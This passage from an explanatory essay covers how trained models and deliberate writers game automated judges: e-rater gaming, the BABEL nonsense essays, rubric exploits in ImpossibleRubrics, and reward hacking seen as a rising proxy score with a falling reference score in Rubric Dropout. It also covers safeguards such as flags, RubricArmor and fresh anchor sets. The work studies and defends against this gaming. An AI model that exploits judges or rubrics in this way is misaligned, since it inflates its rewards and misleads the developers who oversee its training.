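Exemplars are less likely to help with something the rubric omits. A verifier that marks each criterion separately can't lower the score for padding if no criterion mentions it, so the developer has to change the rubric. A judge that gives one overall score might learn that people dislike padding if it sees a long, padded exemplar with a low human score. But that exemplar would have to resemble what the model writes after training, and an anchor set of ordinary responses may not include one like that.

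No published experiment appears to have optimized responses against the same judge with and without anchoring to human scores. Mahmoud and colleagues gave all their verifiers the same grading prompt, so the difference between them came from the models. The strong verifier may have stayed reliable because it was better at assessing unfamiliar responses. A few scored examples might not give a weak model that ability.

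The improvements in agreement from earlier experiments don't answer the question either. The twelve scored essays that raised GPT-5.1's QWK may mainly have made it less severe, which would have little effect on best-of-n selection or GRPO. A direct test would train one copy of the same model against each version of the judge. Trained raters would then score responses from several stages of training without knowing which version was used.

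## Deliberate gaming and the safeguards against it

Test takers can look for a judge's weaknesses on purpose, while a model in training finds them by trial and error. An essay score can affect who gets into graduate school, so test takers had a reason to game the scoring long before language models existed. Testing organizations have therefore studied deliberate gaming for more than 20 years.

### Writers against e-rater

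ETS's e-rater measures features of an essay, such as grammar, vocabulary and organization, and combines them into a score with a regression formula. Before using it to score GRE essays, ETS invited people to fool it. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) explained how the program worked to 27 writers, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. For each question they received, the writers had to write one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and another that it would score lower. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer had intended, scored the 63 essays from 1 to 6.

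The writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 of the essays, and it overrated 26. Eight of these scores were at least two points above the readers' average. The writers were much worse at getting undeserved low scores, succeeding with only 10 of 24 essays. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, notes that e-rater gave a 6 to some essays that the readers scored very low.

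The table compares these essays with ordinary ones that about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote for ETS research in the same period. It shows how often two scores were within one point of each other:

| Essays | Two human readers | E-rater and a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Written in good faith | 99% | 93% |
| Written to mislead e-rater | 92% | 65% |

The high agreement on ordinary essays was a poor guide to how e-rater would do on the misleading ones. The human readers also agreed less often on the misleading essays, but the drop was much smaller. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might give inaccurate scores if it were the only scorer on an important exam. According to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a summary of the same study, later versions flag the type of essay that had misled e-rater most and send those essays straight to human raters.

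### Nonsense essays

Adding flags to e-rater did not protect it from new forms of gaming. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) tested it on 106,239 essays for 100 exam questions, all generated by BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores on three of the five writing tasks, but they were still much higher than the essays deserved.

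Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams to see how often it would flag an honest writer. It flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (The paper's abstract gives 76, which covers only one of the five tasks.) Human raters had given 89 of the 90 a score of 1 or lower or marked them impossible to score.

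Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, replied that the new flag "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could use BABEL during an exam. BABEL was a research tool meant to show that essay-scoring programs reward measurable stand-ins for good writing even when an essay makes no sense. Detecting BABEL's output doesn't fix that weakness. The classifier's task was also easy, because the vocabulary scores of the two groups of essays didn't overlap. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that a partly nonsensical essay would be harder to identify.

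They also tried a more general approach, measuring how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. On four of the five tasks, this separated nearly all the BABEL essays from the real ones. On the fifth, where test takers summarized and compared two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably.

Other researchers made smaller changes to real answers. In a 2014 study that Cahill and colleagues review, Bejar, Flor and colleagues made minor vocabulary changes to GRE essays, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of them. In the same year, Higgins and Heilman tested three programs that score short answers. Some were much easier to fool than others, and the programs' designs didn't show which, so a developer would have to test each judge directly.

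Real test takers seem to rely more on memorized text than on nonsense. On one GRE writing task, e-rater gave essays from mainland China an average score of 3.41, while human raters gave them 2.96. Memorized passages of generic text are one suspected cause, but e-rater also gave too much credit for length and was too lenient on language errors. Deciding what counts as gaming is also hard, because some test takers begin with a memorized template and then add a lot of their own writing.

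### What testing organizations do with unusual responses

Text crafted to game the scoring can inflate an AI judge's scores too. Testing organizations have four main safeguards against such responses, and each may have a counterpart for AI judges.

#### Exemplars of atypical responses

ETS's scoring manual recommends including atypical responses among the exemplars for human raters. A developer could do the same for an AI judge by adding to its prompt a response written to game it, with the low score experts gave that response and a note explaining why. This exemplar might help the judge recognize similar attempts, but it could also lead the judge to underrate honest responses that resemble it. The experiments with scored examples described earlier tested judges on ordinary responses, so they don't show whether either effect occurs.

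#### Flags

E-rater flags essays that are repetitive, off topic, unusually long or full of errors, because its scores for them may be unreliable. In tests before the GRE adopted e-rater, a combination of flags caught 96% of the essays that human raters had given a 0 on one writing task and 93% on the other. Only about 1% and 3% of all essays, respectively, needed a second human score as a result.

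Flags can also catch good essays. E-rater originally flagged every essay longer than 800 words. On one task, most of the flagged essays had between 800 and 1,000 words, and human raters had given 74% of these the top score of 6. ETS therefore raised the limit to 1,000 words.

A developer using an AI judge could flag responses that are unusually long, that closely resemble many others, or that two judges score very differently. But training can make an unusual kind of response normal. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on science questions until every response reached the maximum length. A flag for responses much longer than the rest would have caught none of them, so developers have to compare responses with those from before training.

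If flagged responses earn no reward, training may also teach the model to write overrated responses that the flag misses. Programs that detect AI-written essays have a related problem. Zu, Fauss and Li (2025), in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, point out that the essays being checked may come from different models than those used to train the detector.

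#### Referral to expert raters

A flag is only useful if someone can score the response properly. If an AI judge evaluates a few thousand responses and flags 1% of them, experts have a few dozen to read. Training produces far more responses than that. Yang and colleagues' science data contained 29,418 prompts, and the model wrote 16 responses to each, or about 470,000 in a single pass. Flagging 1% would send about 4,700 to people.

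A stronger AI judge could score these responses instead. The one Yang and colleagues used for checking costs about 20 times as much as their training judge, so sending it 1% of the responses would add about 20% to the cost of judging. But the stronger judge may make some of the same errors as the weaker one, and referral doesn't correct overrated responses that go unflagged.

#### A human score beside the machine's

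When ETS introduced e-rater to the GRE in 2008, it used the program only to check human raters. One person scored each essay, and that score was final if e-rater's was within half a point of it. Otherwise, a second person scored the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. An essay that gamed e-rater but not the human rater would therefore get a second human score, not a higher grade. This was still expensive, because ETS expected 41% of essays on one task and 47% on the other to need a second human score.

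The same arrangement could protect an AI judge's scores on an exam, but it isn't practical when every response in a training run needs a reward. People could score a random sample of the responses to see whether the judge had begun to overrate them. But the model would already have received the inflated rewards, and someone would have to decide when to stop training or change the judge.

### Attacks on rubrics from current models

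Language models now often write the rubrics for AI judges, and a crafted answer can exploit a mistake in a rubric even if the judge applies the rubric correctly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that pressed for a conclusion the supplied documents didn't support. An honest answer had to explain why that conclusion couldn't be reached.

Eleven models each wrote a rubric for every question. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer alongside an honest one. Qin and colleagues had prepared a list of permitted and prohibited claims for each question that the rubric-writing models didn't see. They counted a rubric as exploited if the crafted answer scored at least as high as the honest one and violated this list. Claude Opus 5 also checked for violations.

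One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no prevention trials and gave no such probability. The rubric, which Claude Sonnet wrote, gave full credit on this point for an answer of 0%, although a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. The crafted answer scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

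Across 150 questions, the share of rubrics that the crafted answers exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4 mini. On 45 hard questions, it ranged from 36% to 98%. These rates are high partly because Qin and colleagues chose questions on which at least two of three earlier models had failed. When they wrote rubrics for the same 45 questions directly from the lists of permitted claims, no attack succeeded. A true success rate of about 6% could produce no successes in 45 attempts, but the contrast suggests the rubrics caused most of the failures.

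Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the hard questions, the exploitation rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Even without correcting for the three comparisons, only Sonnet 5's drop was larger than chance would easily explain.

A single rubric is also a poor measure of how well a model writes rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard questions, and for 27 of those questions, some rubrics failed and others did not.

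The rates also depend heavily on which model checks for violations. When Qin and colleagues had three models check the same 45 crafted answers, with the rubrics and scores unchanged, the exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment shows that even recent models write rubrics that others can exploit, but it doesn't establish how often.

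### Repairing a rubric before training

A developer can also use crafted answers to improve a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this before any training. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A verifier confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate model confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

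For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. A response that names Paris but places France in Asia would get full marks. The repaired rubric also checks where the response places France.

The researchers tested the rubrics by having a verifier use them to pick the better of two responses. Averaged over nine test sets, the verifier picked correctly 70.1% of the time with rubrics from a simple prompt, 74.0% with the best alternative method, and 77.1% with RubricArmor. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria.

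Most of the gain depended on the attacking model writing out the flawed responses. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote responses that met the rubric but weren't deliberately flawed. Similarly, NAEP uses real student answers when developing its scoring guides to find problems that reviewers didn't predict.

The researchers then trained three Qwen models with the rubrics as rewards. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. For the 7-billion-parameter model, its raw win rate on one benchmark was slightly lower than the best alternative's (39.6% against 40.0%), but its win rate was higher after adjusting for response length (33.6% against 31.9%). This suggests that the model trained with RubricArmor gained less from writing longer answers.

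That is only indirect evidence that RubricArmor prevents gaming. The study compared finished models and didn't show whether their quality peaked and then fell during training. AI judges graded the benchmark responses, and no people rescored them. The method's defect checks also rely on language models, so a defect these models don't detect will stay in the rubric.

### Scoring part of the rubric at a time

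*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric unchanged but randomly drops some of its criteria from the reward calculation at each training step. A shortcut that satisfies a single criterion then earns nothing extra whenever that criterion is dropped.

Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models without this safeguard, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions outside the training data. GPT-4o mini's grades were the proxy score, and Claude's were the reference score. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reference score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising and reached 72%. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

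With dropout, the reward becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

As before, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the judge's mark. The new term $m_k$ is 1 if the program keeps the criterion and 0 if not. All responses to one prompt are scored on the same criteria at a given step, so their rewards remain comparable.

Dropout probably helps because of the noise it adds. Suppose one response is 4 points ahead of its group on a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. If dropout keeps each criterion with a probability of one half, both have an average lead of 2 points before the reward calculation rescales it. But the first response's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's standard deviation is 1. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from responses that are better on several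 criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the method rather than a proven explanation.

The table shows the average reference score late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

| Model size and benchmark | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
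| 1.7 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8 billion, ResearchQA | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, ResearchQA | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, ResearchQA | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The largest gains were 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. The HealthBench-Hard gain, which came from the 4-billion-parameter model with about half the criteria removed, is doubtful because when the researchers repeated that run, the score was 23.1%, about the same as with the full rubric. Nearly all the other results come from a single run each. The ResearchQA gains are more convincing because they appeared for every model size and at both dropout rates.

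Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak of 67.5% would have kept a better model than continuing with dropout. But finding that peak requires a reference score, so dropout is more useful when the developer can't check that score often enough to know when to stop.

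Removing too much of the rubric can lower a model's score. With about 60% of the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.7% on HealthBench-Hard late in training, slightly below the 28.2% it scored with the full rubric. A different method, which gave extra weight to the criteria that best separated the responses, scored 27.0%.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and the program removes each with a probability of one half, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore removed similar criteria as a group, which raised the late reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain is again uncertain because it is measured against the weaker of the two 4-billion runs.

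Dropout doesn't make the judge more accurate. At step 600 of training with half the criteria removed, GPT-4o mini still gave credit where Claude did not on 38% of all HealthBench-Hard criteria, compared with 42% after training with the full rubric. Dropout also can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers. Because the reference score came from another AI judge, the study doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers.

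### Fresh anchor sets

A developer could build new anchor sets by sampling the model's responses at several points in training and having trained raters score them without seeing the judge's scores. Comparing the two sets of scores would show whether the judge still agreed with the raters on the model's latest responses.

A fresh set can reveal a problem that the original set was very likely to miss. Suppose training raises the share of an overrated type of response from 0.1%, as in the earlier example, to 3%. A new sample of 100 then has about a 95% chance of including at least one such response.

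The developer should draw most of these responses at random. Picking the highest-scoring ones finds flaws faster, but any judge with random errors will tend to overrate the responses it scores highest. A fair comparison would therefore be between the highest-scoring responses from before and after training.

The number of responses needed depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose the differences between the judge's and people's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale. With 100 responses from before training and 100 from later, the standard error of the change in the average difference is about 0.14. The developer could detect a shift of about 0.3 points, but not one of 0.1.

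Human scoring makes these checks slow. If three people score 100 responses at each of five points in training, their 1,500 scores take 125 hours at five minutes each, before any discussion of disagreements. By comparison, Yang and colleagues' stronger AI judge graded 1,000 HealthBench-Hard answers every 20 steps. A practical compromise would be to use an AI judge for frequent checks and people for a few larger ones, especially when the proxy and reference scores start to diverge.

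Using the new scores only to refit a simple score mapping wouldn't change which responses training rewards. The developer would have to revise the rubric, replace the judge or add some of the new responses to the judge's prompt as scored examples. The model could then learn to exploit a different weakness, so the developer would need another fresh set of scored responses later. ETS has followed the same cycle with e-rater, adding flags as new tricks appeared.

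The studies of Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor didn't test fresh human scores. In the experiments with deliberately biased judges, people scored some responses from training, but only to check the reference score. A direct test would compare a judge that receives fresh human-scored responses with one that receives the same number of new human scores for ordinary responses. Otherwise, any improvement might come from having more human scores rather than from the responses being fresh.
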